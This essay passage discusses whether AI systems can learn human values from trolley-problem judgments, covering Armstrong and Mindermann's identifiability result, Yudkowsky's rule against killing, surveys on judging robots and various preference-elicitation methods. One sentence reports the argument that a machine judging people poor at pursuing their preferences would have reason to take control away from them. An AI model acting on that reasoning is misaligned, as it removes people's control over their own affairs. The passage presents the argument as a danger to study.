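Even if researchers could record every answer a person would ever give to any dilemma, before a chatbot had influenced her, they might still not know what she values. They could predict her next answer perfectly, but her answers would reflect both her values and her mistakes. This is a problem of identifiability, or whether any amount of data could single out one set of values as the right explanation.

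### Values and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain behaviour with two components. A reward function scores everything a person might do, according to what she wants. A planner, which includes all her biases and limitations, turns those scores into behaviour. A machine that watches her can observe only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the scores are.

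Value learning also has milder ambiguities. For example, doubling all of someone's scores leaves their order the same, so a machine serving her would act the same way. If she were perfectly rational, watching her in enough different settings would resolve most of the other ambiguities. But more watching doesn't help when nobody knows how rational she is, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for a machine that can already predict what she would do in every situation.

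Suppose Maria says no to Footbridge, and consider two explanations:

- **Explanation A:** Maria wants as few deaths as possible, but she also thinks that pushing someone is as bad as six deaths. She makes no mistake.
- **Explanation B:** Maria cares only about the number of deaths. The thought of pushing someone revolts her, and this distorts her answer by as much as six deaths would.

If a push kills one person and saves n, its score is n − 1 − 6 under both explanations. Maria says yes when the score is positive, so she says no to a push that saves five and yes to one that saves eight. Both explanations predict the same answer for every n because they differ only in whether the 6 belongs to her values or her planner.

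Now suppose that a robot without Maria's revulsion stands on the bridge, and that it acts on her values.

| People on the track | Maria's answer, A or B | Robot, if A is right | Robot, if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | Does not push | Pushes |
| 5 | No | Does not push | Pushes |
| 8 | Yes | Pushes | Pushes |

A different kind of question, such as the trapdoor version, might show whether Maria objects to the shove or to the use of the man's body, but someone would still have to decide whether her objection is a value or an error. The same goes for the penalty on pushing in the model fitted to Switch, Loop and Footbridge.

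### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They argue that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does.
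- She wants only to do exactly what she does, and she succeeds.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she always picks her worst option.

Each program needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

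Every explanation also has a mirror image of about the same complexity. In the mirror image of A, Maria wants people to die, enjoys the idea of pushing them, and always chooses the option she wants least. This fits all her answers. A robot that acted on these values would push the man when five people were in danger, and would have even more reason to push him if the track were empty.

The argument about absurd explanations is less secure than the one about mirror images, because Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than necessary. Human behaviour is so complicated that the shortest description of it might be an account of what people really want and how they really think. But even then, the mirror image would need only a couple of extra minus signs, so simplicity would barely count against it.

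Nobody would take the mirror image seriously. People attribute values and mistakes to each other all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs, which they call normative assumptions, about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply these beliefs. The assumption that people rarely want the opposite of what they choose rules out the mirror image. Choosing between A and B requires a more controversial assumption. Someone who agrees with Greene that personal force is morally irrelevant may prefer B, but would be relying on the moral premise of his debunking argument.

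A machine can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously, either. If it makes no assumptions about human rationality, then whatever it does, its loss will be at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function it can't rule out.

### Looking inside, or intervening

Knowing how a person decides might help show what she wants when her choices don't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. Calling makes sense for both of these opposite aims. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or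 from Bob's manner.

That works only if the labels in the code mean what they seem to mean, and a brain has no labels. A scan might show that Maria has a strong emotional reaction to pushing the man, but not whether that reaction distorts her values or is how she experiences them.

Researchers can also intervene instead of watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a person who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results. Suppose an option works 60% of the time, but she mistakes half of its failures for successes. She will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option works 80% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices, and doesn't know how well the option works, can only guess which person is which.

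The observer can detect a bias that grows with a person's confidence, as confirmation bias does, by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person can be led to abandon the option this way, while someone confident enough in it will explain the failures away and keep choosing it. The same test may not detect a fixed bias. Experiments can therefore reveal some errors that observation misses, if researchers know what kind of error to look for. But these are errors about what happened, and A and B can disagree about Maria even if she understands the facts of Footbridge perfectly.

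### A rule for people who deceive themselves

Maria might refuse to push someone off a bridge because refusing is part of a rule that usually leads to good results. Her refusal would then be a means to those results, rather than a basic value or a mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) points out that people often choose things for what they expect to follow, as someone choosing between two cars may think about how well each will age. Common reward learning methods can wrongly treat such a means as something people value in itself.

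In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues that people need such rules because they run on "corrupted hardware". In his account, humans evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves. Someone who feels sure that a ruthless act would benefit everyone therefore has reason to distrust the feeling. Thinking harder may not help, because the same brain does the thinking. Yudkowsky proposes the paradoxical-sounding rule that people should refuse to murder even when a murder seems certain to help the tribe, because the tribe does better if its members follow that rule.

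In Footbridge, the push is certain to save the five. Yudkowsky imagines telling a philosopher that no human can be in a position to know this. He would say that a society of AIs that power could not corrupt would be right to push the man, but that he himself would refuse. He admits that this answer seems like a dodge, since life can force similar choices on us. Any legal system, for instance, has to accept jailing some innocent people to catch the guilty. But he still thinks that the rule against killing is justified by its results and is not right in itself. He says that a well-designed AI would probably find a third option, but that if there really were only two, he would not be alarmed if it decided to push.

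The same values could support different rules for people and AIs. Suppose 100 people each feel certain that pushing someone would save five lives, but only ten of them are right. If they all push, they kill 100 people and save 50. If 100 AIs are equally certain and 95 of them are right, they kill 100 people and save 475 when they all push. Someone who cared only about saving lives would want a rule against pushing for the people but not for the AIs.

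What a machine should copy therefore depends on why Maria refuses. If she values not pushing people, it should copy the refusal. If revulsion distorts her answer, it should copy her concern for lives but not the revulsion. If she is following a rule that protects her from self-deception, it should copy her concern for lives and adopt rules that suit its own weaknesses, which may differ from hers. Yudkowsky, for example, imagines creatures who overestimate the harm they do to others. Without a rule to benefit themselves even when doing so seems to hurt the tribe, they would stop breathing for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

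Yudkowsky's argument fits a seizure of power better than it fits Footbridge. The person who pushes the man gains nothing, so a self-serving bias would not make the push look better than it is, although ordinary overconfidence might.

A machine also has good reasons to keep the rule, even if the rule exists only to guard against human weaknesses. Yudkowsky argues that corruption by power is a specific biological adaptation that would not appear spontaneously in an AI. But language models learn from human writing and feedback, and training can introduce unintended faults, as seems to have happened with Llama 3.1's bias towards inaction. If developers can't check whether a machine's certainty is justified, they have much the same reason to restrict it as people have to restrict themselves. A malicious user could also invent a story in which a killing would save five people, and a machine that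 never kills would be harder to exploit. Yudkowsky himself accepts that an AI living among humans would have to consider what people might learn from its example.

More people die under the rule whenever the machine is right, and uncertainty about Maria's values isn't necessarily a reason to keep it. With five people on the track, pushing is worth −2 if explanation A is right and +4 if B is right. If the machine assigns A probability q, the expected value of pushing is 4 − 6q. It would push unless it was at least two-thirds sure that Maria's objection was a value, and it can't determine q from her answers. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a related danger. A machine that served people's preferences, and judged that people were bad at pursuing them, would have a reason to take control away from them.

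### Judgments depend on who acts

People may want machines to behave differently from humans, in which case their answers about a human bystander are the wrong evidence. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, with two online experiments and 316 participants. Participants expected a robot, more strongly than a human, to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and they blamed the robot more for failing to do so. They generally thought a human was permitted to make the sacrifice, but blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing.

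Later results are mixed. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, told students what a railway worker or an AI program had done in Switch. On a 100-point scale, students blamed the AI more than the worker (44 against 32), whether or not it had turned the trolley. Another 194 students judged Footbridge. They gave pushing a morality score of 38, compared with 64 for doing nothing, and whether a human or an AI had pushed made no significant difference. These students did not seem to exempt the AI as Yudkowsky would.

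The expectation that robots should save the larger number also depends on who is in danger. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, about rescuing people after an accident. Participants judged a robot more favourably when it rescued one innocent victim than when it rescued two people who had caused the accident. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* reports nine studies in which people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because they thought machines lacked a complete mind.

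The machines that make these choices are also built by people. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. Diverting the train would save them but kill another miner on a side rail, which makes the case more like Switch than Footbridge. Each participant judged a repairman, a robot, a robot programmed by the company's engineers, or the engineers themselves.

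| Who participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | They should divert it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programming mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot to divert it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Chen and Xie found no significant difference between the repairman and the robot. This agrees with a later set of 13 studies by Malle and others, which found that people apply similar norms to humans and robots but blame humans less for doing nothing. Chen and Xie's participants were less willing to approve the sacrifice when the story mentioned the programming. The evidence is clearest between the two descriptions of the robot, where gaps of about 9 and 10 percentage points were both statistically significant. Judgments about what the programmed robot and the engineers should do did not differ significantly from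 those about the repairman. Most participants still favoured diverting the train in every version.

Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. Programming a robot turns one tragic choice into a standing policy, which people may find harder to accept than a repairman's decision in an emergency. Or people may object to letting a machine make the decision at all. Among participants who read about the programmed robot, 12.4% gave the second kind of reason, compared with 5.6% of those who judged the engineers. Chen and Xie used a language model to sort these reasons and treat the results as tentative. They did not say whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data, and people might judge the two differently.

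### What the stories leave out

Suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of its flood gates. Opening one gate would make 5,000 people in a town safer but increase the danger to 50 people in a village. Some of the villagers have accepted money to live with the risk, and a public agency has published rules about when to open the gate. A system that had learned from Switch and Footbridge would have very little information for deciding whether to open it.

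Those cases don't measure how people think about risk, because their outcomes are certain. Two people who refuse to push the man might disagree about whether the city may expose a villager to a one-in-a-million chance of drowning. The cases also don't measure how much consent matters to people, because nobody in them has agreed to anything. In a choice model, consent would be 0 in every case, so any weight on it would fit the answers equally well. But in a new case where the villagers had consented and everything else was evenly balanced, a weight of 0 would predict 50% approval and a weight of 3 would predict 95%.

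Unlike the bystander at the switch, the city's system would also be part of an institution that people could question or vote to change. Its decisions would affect where people build their houses and whether they believe the next flood warning, long after the water went down. And because the bystander has exactly two options, the answers don't show how long a machine should spend looking for a third while the danger grows. Researchers can write cases that include any of these features, but asking more people about Switch and Footbridge won't provide the missing information.

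### From what people judge to what a machine ought to do

Even a survey that measured all of this would describe only what people think. If it found that most people think the robot should divert the train, a developer would need another premise to conclude that the robot *ought* to divert it, such as that robots ought to do what most people think they should. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is without a further assumption.

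The developer could ask people whether robots ought to follow the majority. If most said yes, that would be another fact about what people think, and the developer would need another premise to conclude anything about what robots ought to do. At some point the developer has to defend a premise by argument.

The choice of premise can change the result. Chen and Xie point out that a designer could follow the norms people apply to humans, to machines, or to engineers who program machines. In their experiment, 78.7% of participants said the robot should divert the train, and 65.3% said the engineers should program it to. A gap that large could reverse the majority in a more closely divided case. The designer must also choose whether to ask what is permissible or what someone should do, since 89 of the 1,002 participants said diverting the train was impermissible but should happen anyway.

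Disagreement makes the missing premise harder to defend. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three methods of choosing a machine's values: collecting judgments from the public, training a model on people's feedback, and training it to follow written principles. According to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, a summary from their research group, they argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to think the machine's answers are correct or enough political legitimacy to impose them. A survey lacks much of what makes an election legitimate. Visitors to the Moral Machine were not voting on a law, and people who disliked the result could not complain to a representative or overturn it in a later vote.

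*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* treats the Moral Machine data as a description of people's responses. It argues that because those responses express conflicting values, successful alignment depends on developers intending to avoid perpetuating harmful, partial or parochial preferences. But developers must make their own moral judgments to decide which preferences those are. If they ignored the Moral Machine visitors' preference for saving women over men, for example, they would have to defend a view about equality. They could use the survey to estimate how many people might object, but not to determine whether the objectors were wrong.

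## What else could people be asked?

People could tell a developer much more than whether they would push the man, though no survey can supply the moral premise that the developer needs. Some researchers have changed the question, and others have asked for reasons or values instead of a verdict. A few writers on AI safety want to work out what people would want if they knew more.

| What people do | What it adds to a single answer | What it costs | Tested with people? |
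|---|---|---|---|
| Judge two cases together | Which principle they keep when two conflict | The second case changes the choice | Yes |
| Choose without knowing which person in the story they will be | A view less influenced by self-interest | The set-up partly decides the answer | Yes |
| Say that they are torn or don't mind | The difference between a hard choice and an unimportant one | Some people will use it to avoid the question | Yes |
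| Explain their reasons or values | Concerns that the researcher had not thought of | It takes longer, and people misreport their reasons | Yes |
| Judge exceptions to ordinary rules | When a rule gives way, and why | It helps less when one person loses everything | Yes |
| Answer many short hypotheticals, which a machine combines | Their wishes about their own values | The machine must already understand people well | No |
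| Let a machine work out what they would want if better informed | Correction of their mistakes | Someone must decide what counts as a mistake | No |

### Judging two cases together

Someone who answers Switch and Footbridge separately never has to choose between them. Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, put two such emergencies into one story. One switch would drop a large man through a trapdoor to save five workers, and another would divert a runaway boxcar onto one worker to save three. Participants had time to use only one switch. Two other groups each read about only one emergency. The study had 300 participants.

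| | Drop the man, saving five | Divert the boxcar, saving three | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who would act, each case judged alone | 41% | 75.5% | |
| Both cases judged together | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| Both together, if nobody's views had changed | 41% | 34.5% | 24.5% |

Diverting was much more popular than dropping when people judged each case separately, but dropping was more popular when they judged the cases together. Much of this reversal could happen without anyone changing their mind, as the last row shows. Suppose everyone who would drop the man would also divert the boxcar, and would rather save five than three. The 41% who accept dropping would then choose it, the 24.5% who reject even diverting would do nothing, and only the remaining 34.5% would divert, making dropping the most popular choice.

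Only 18% diverted the boxcar, and that does need explaining. Most of the people who would otherwise have diverted it seem to have chosen to do nothing. Barak-Corren and Bazerman suggest that people who compare the cases look for a principle they can put into words. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are both easy to state. Diverting the boxcar while refusing to drop the man requires something like the doctrine of double effect, which few people can state.

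In a second experiment, the researchers asked people who had chosen to do nothing which other option they would pick if they had to. Of 62 people, 37 would drop the man and 20 would divert the boxcar. So refusing to act doesn't always mean that someone objects to using people in general. A third experiment found a small but real reversal. People who rated only one act gave diverting 6.0 out of 10 for morality and dropping 5.0, but people who compared the two directly rated dropping as slightly more moral.

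This method adds only one question, but it needs trolley-style cases because the comparison is informative only if the two cases are otherwise alike. It also favours principles that are easy to state. A person may care about the difference between using someone and harming them as a side effect without being able to explain it. The story used a trapdoor, so the results don't show whether people would still object to *pushing* after making the comparison.

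### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls, who named reflective equilibrium, also proposed that fair principles are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) turned this idea into an exercise in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* and tested it in seven experiments with 6,261 people.

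In the Footbridge version, participants imagine that they are equally likely to be any of the six people in danger. They then say what they would want the bystander to do, thinking only of themselves. A participant would have a five in six chance of living if the bystander pushes, and a one in six chance otherwise. Afterwards they answer the ordinary version of Footbridge. People who had done the exercise were more likely to approve of the push than people who had not. The exercise had similar effects on responses to a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars and a real choice between a more and a less effective charity.

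Huang and colleagues tested whether the exercise changes people's answers just by making them do arithmetic. They gave 735 people a dilemma about a self-driving car that can save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. One group imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger, as they would if they were equally likely to be anyone in the story. The other group imagined a nine in ten chance. Both groups had to think about probabilities and other people's positions, but the first group was later more willing to sacrifice the passenger.

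The exercise is most useful when people have something to gain from their answer. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked 414 people, and then another 1,276, who should get a hospital's last ventilator. A 65-year-old had arrived just before a 25-year-old, and whichever patient got it would live to 80. Older participants usually opposed giving it to the younger patient, but favoured doing so after imagining they had an equal chance of being either one.

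Respondents to Footbridge aren't on the bridge or the track, so they have less self-interest to set aside. In this case, the exercise mainly replaces a question about what one may do to a man with a question about odds. If a person has an equal chance of being anyone involved, their chance of living is the share of people who survive, so anyone who wants to live will choose to save the larger number. A deontologist can object that the man on the bridge never entered such a lottery.

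Other versions of the veil can give different results. Rawls did not give his imagined choosers any odds, while the economist John Harsanyi gave them an equal chance of being anyone. *Moral Decision Making* raises this as a problem for the exercise, along with the instruction to be selfish. Bruno (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, tested conditions based on both theories with self-driving car dilemmas. The veil's effect seemed to depend on the order in which participants learned the facts.

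*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* applies the veil to general principles for an AI assistant instead of individual cases. People who did not know their own position more often wanted the assistant to put the worst-off members of a group first. In the first three studies, but not the fourth, they were also more likely to stand by their choice on reflection. Answers to Footbridge can't show whether people prefer helping the worst-off or saving the most people, because someone dies whatever the bystander does. To find out, a designer would need cases in which the two conflict.

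### Letting people say they can't decide

In the PhilPapers survey, roughly a quarter of philosophers took neither side on Switch, and about a fifth took neither side on Footbridge. A survey that forced a choice would have counted them as taking a side. Offering a third option can also change the overall result, as the option of equal treatment did in the dilemmas about self-driving cars.

A single "don't know" button groups together people who are torn, people who are indifferent, and people who want to know whether the man's body would really stop the trolley. Philosophers can tell torn people from indifferent ones by improving one option slightly. If the push would save six people instead of five, someone who was indifferent should now favour pushing, while someone torn between saving lives and respecting the man will probably still be torn.

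Trolley cases suit this test well because a researcher can change only the number of people on the track. However, each extra option splits the sample. A researcher could offer the option first, then ask those who choose it which way they lean, and record both answers.

### Asking for reasons and values

Interviews can reveal concerns that a data set leaves out. Vijay Keswani and others interviewed 20 people about who should receive a kidney. The participants gave the same facts different weights, used shortcuts to simplify hard choices, and sometimes changed their minds or felt unsure of their decisions, for instance because they wanted more information. Twenty interviews can't show how common each of these is, but researchers can use them to decide what to include in a larger survey. The choice model from Cousins and colleagues allows for shortcuts like these.

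In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to collect values on a larger scale. A chatbot asked each participant what they would pay attention to when responding to a difficult request, and turned the answer into a short description of a value. Participants then read about someone who had moved from one value to another in that situation, and judged whether the person had become wiser. The results form a "moral graph", in which arrows lead from each value to those that people consider wiser. An AI system would use the values ranked highest for its situation.

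Five hundred Americans tried this on three divisive questions, including one from a girl seeking advice about abortion. Eighty-nine percent felt that the process represented them well, and the same share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value did not rank first. That is encouraging for a method meant to settle disagreements, but satisfaction with a process doesn't make its results right. The chatbot may also have shaped the values it recorded, since chatbots can influence people's moral judgments without their noticing.

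A moral graph for Footbridge would record the concerns behind people's yes or no answers. One person might attend to the man's right to decide what happens to his body, and another to the families of the five. If most people thought that moving from the second concern to the first made someone wiser, a machine could apply that judgment to cases without a bridge. The study did not include trolley dilemmas, so nobody knows whether people would agree about them as readily.

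People's explanations are also less reliable than they seem. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) describes an experiment in which men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the more attractive one. The researchers sometimes secretly handed the man the photograph he had rejected. Few men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they had chosen it. One reason they gave was that they liked her smile, even though the woman they had actually chosen looked solemn. People in interviews may likewise make up a value to explain an answer. Trolley cases can help check whether a stated value fits a person's answers. If Ann says she objects to using people but approves of both Loop and the trapdoor, her stated value doesn't explain her verdicts.

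### When people accept exceptions to a rule

A third approach is to study how people decide that a rule does not apply. The cognitive scientist Sydney Levine and her colleagues have developed two models of this.

The first, published in 2020, concerns universalisation, or asking "What if everybody did that?" In one of its stories, a fisherman wants to use a powerful new hook. A few people could use it safely, but if many did, the fish would die out. Participants objected more when many others would also have liked to use the hook, even though one man's use of it would do no harm. Neither the harm from a single act nor a fixed rule about hooks can explain this. Children showed a similar pattern.

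The second model is virtual bargaining. People imagine what those affected would agree to if they could negotiate, and allow an exception to a rule if they would reach a deal. Suppose a stranger will pay your absent neighbour a million dollars if you paint her mailbox blue right now. Painting it breaks a rule about other people's property, but she would almost certainly agree to it. In 2024, Levine's group reported experiments in which this model explained judgments about rule-breaking that models based only on rules or outcomes could not.

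Footbridge is a hard case for virtual bargaining because the answer depends on when the bargain takes place. If the six people could negotiate before knowing where they would be standing, they might all agree to a push, as in the veil exercise. Once the man knows he is on the bridge, nothing the others could offer would make up for his death. Universalisation doesn't give a clear answer either. If everyone felt free to push, people might stay off bridges, but they might also keep using them because runaway trolleys are so rare.

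In 2025, Levine and a larger group proposed resource-rational contractualism as a guide for AI systems. Contractualists hold that an act is acceptable if the people it affects could agree to it under suitable conditions. Working out such an agreement takes time, so a system would use shortcuts when it could, such as following a familiar rule, and reason more carefully about unusual or serious cases. Experiments support some of these shortcuts as descriptions of human judgment, but the plan for AI is still mainly a proposal. Trolley cases could help test it because they involve a conflict between a familiar rule and the best overall outcome. They would provide little evidence about the everyday agreements that the system would mostly be used for.

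### Armstrong's short questions

Stuart Armstrong, who showed with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's values, has proposed to get around this by looking inside people's thinking for what he calls partial preferences. These are comparisons between two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as the person's preferences is an assumption, but the assumption rules out absurd explanations in which people want the opposite of whatever they choose.

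People haven't compared most of the situations a machine might face, so someone has to ask them. But a question can create a preference, and a long conversation gives the questioner many chances to steer the answer. Armstrong therefore suggests "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that need little explanation and barely change the person's state of mind. A system would group similar preferences, extend them to new situations and add them up, weighted by their strength. It would also count people's wishes about their own preferences.

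Suppose Maria thinks that pushing someone is as bad as six deaths, not counting the death it causes. A push that kills one person and saves five saves four lives on net, so its score is 4 − 6 = −2 and she refuses. Suppose she also wishes she were less squeamish, strongly enough to halve the weight of her revulsion. The score becomes 4 − 3 = +1, and a system acting for her would push. The system would not push if she were instead glad that she could never push a man off a bridge.

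Footbridge is short enough to be a one-step hypothetical, but Armstrong would give people's answers to it less weight than their answers about ordinary life. He argues that people's concepts may no longer fit together in the usual way in extreme situations. He would also correct factual mistakes, such as a false belief that the man's body could not stop the trolley.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure on people, although Armstrong has described a toy model. He gave this approach at least a 10% chance of making safe AI possible. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that much of the difficulty is hidden in the first step, because a machine might already need a good general understanding of people to work out which mental picture lies behind an answer. It also argues that people's views on how to combine their preferences may be unreliable, since they often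 say things about this that would be disastrous if acted on.

A possible use for trolley cases comes up in the discussion that follows the critique. The critic points out that people who agree about every everyday case can still reach very different conclusions about trolley problems. Another participant proposes that a machine should find all the reasonable ways of extending someone's answers to new cases, create examples where those ways give different results, and ask the person about them. Philosophers have used trolley cases in much the same way to choose between principles. The objection is that people's answers are least reliable on examples chosen for being unusual.

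### What people would want if they knew more

Muehlhauser and Helm think no existing moral theory would be safe to give to an extremely powerful machine. They are also wary of training such a machine on particular cases, since it might learn the wrong principle and would meet situations unlike any in its training. They recommend starting from what people would want if they knew more, had more of the desires they wish they had, and had formed those desires in ways they approve of. Philosophers call such accounts ideal preference theories. A well-known version for AI is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), which would look for wishes that humanity would converge on.

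Muehlhauser and Helm list several advantages of using idealised preferences. Doing so would leave room for moral progress, because a machine would not be stuck with the values people held when it was built. Reflection might also remove contradictions within one person's values, simplify them, and bring different people's values closer together. For example, two people who worship different gods might disagree less if both learned that neither god existed.

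Nobody can directly test what people would judge if they were fully informed, because nobody is fully informed. The closest experiments ask people to think longer or look at a case from another angle, but the order of the cases still influenced the judgments of philosophers who had done a great deal of both. Muehlhauser and Helm leave many questions open, including which procedure to use, whose values to start from, how far people would converge, and whether small errors in the procedure would matter.

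A deeper objection is that any procedure for improving preferences builds in values of its own. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest, for example, that researchers might find a person's more consistent values in the brain system that plans ahead, and treat the influence of "model-free" learning as a deviation. If Cushman and Crockett are right that the aversion to pushing comes from model-free learning, this approach would remove Maria's objection before anyone had asked whether she stands by it. A procedure that gave more weight to what people would be ashamed to have done might keep her objection.

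One reply is to let each person set the standard. Maria's revulsion would then count for less only if she wanted it to. Both proposals include some form of this idea, but the designers still have to decide what happens when her wishes conflict, or when her wish to change a value is weaker than the value itself. They also have to decide how much to correct. Armstrong would remove errors of fact and keep the rest, so a bigot's preferences would remain bigoted. Muehlhauser and Helm hope that reflection would change more.

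Armstrong's other reply is to admit that the result is constructed, with some arbitrary choices, and to hope that any sensible set of choices would avoid disaster. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid outcomes that nearly everyone would hate, but it helps less with Footbridge, where sensible choices lead to opposite answers. Defenders of idealisation can also point out that taking people's first answers at face value is itself a choice, which gives authority to whatever wording, mood or order of cases happened to produce them.

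No neutral method is available, but designers could at least find out what each method assumes. Cecchini and colleagues propose collecting intuitions about both general principles and particular cases, without giving priority to either. General principles attract wider agreement but are vague, while judgments about cases can illustrate, challenge or test them. Trolley cases could do the same for procedures. Suppose two procedures start from the same person's answers, and one would have a machine push the man while the other would not. The procedures then differ on a moral question, and the designers can ask the person which result she accepts before a machine acts for her.
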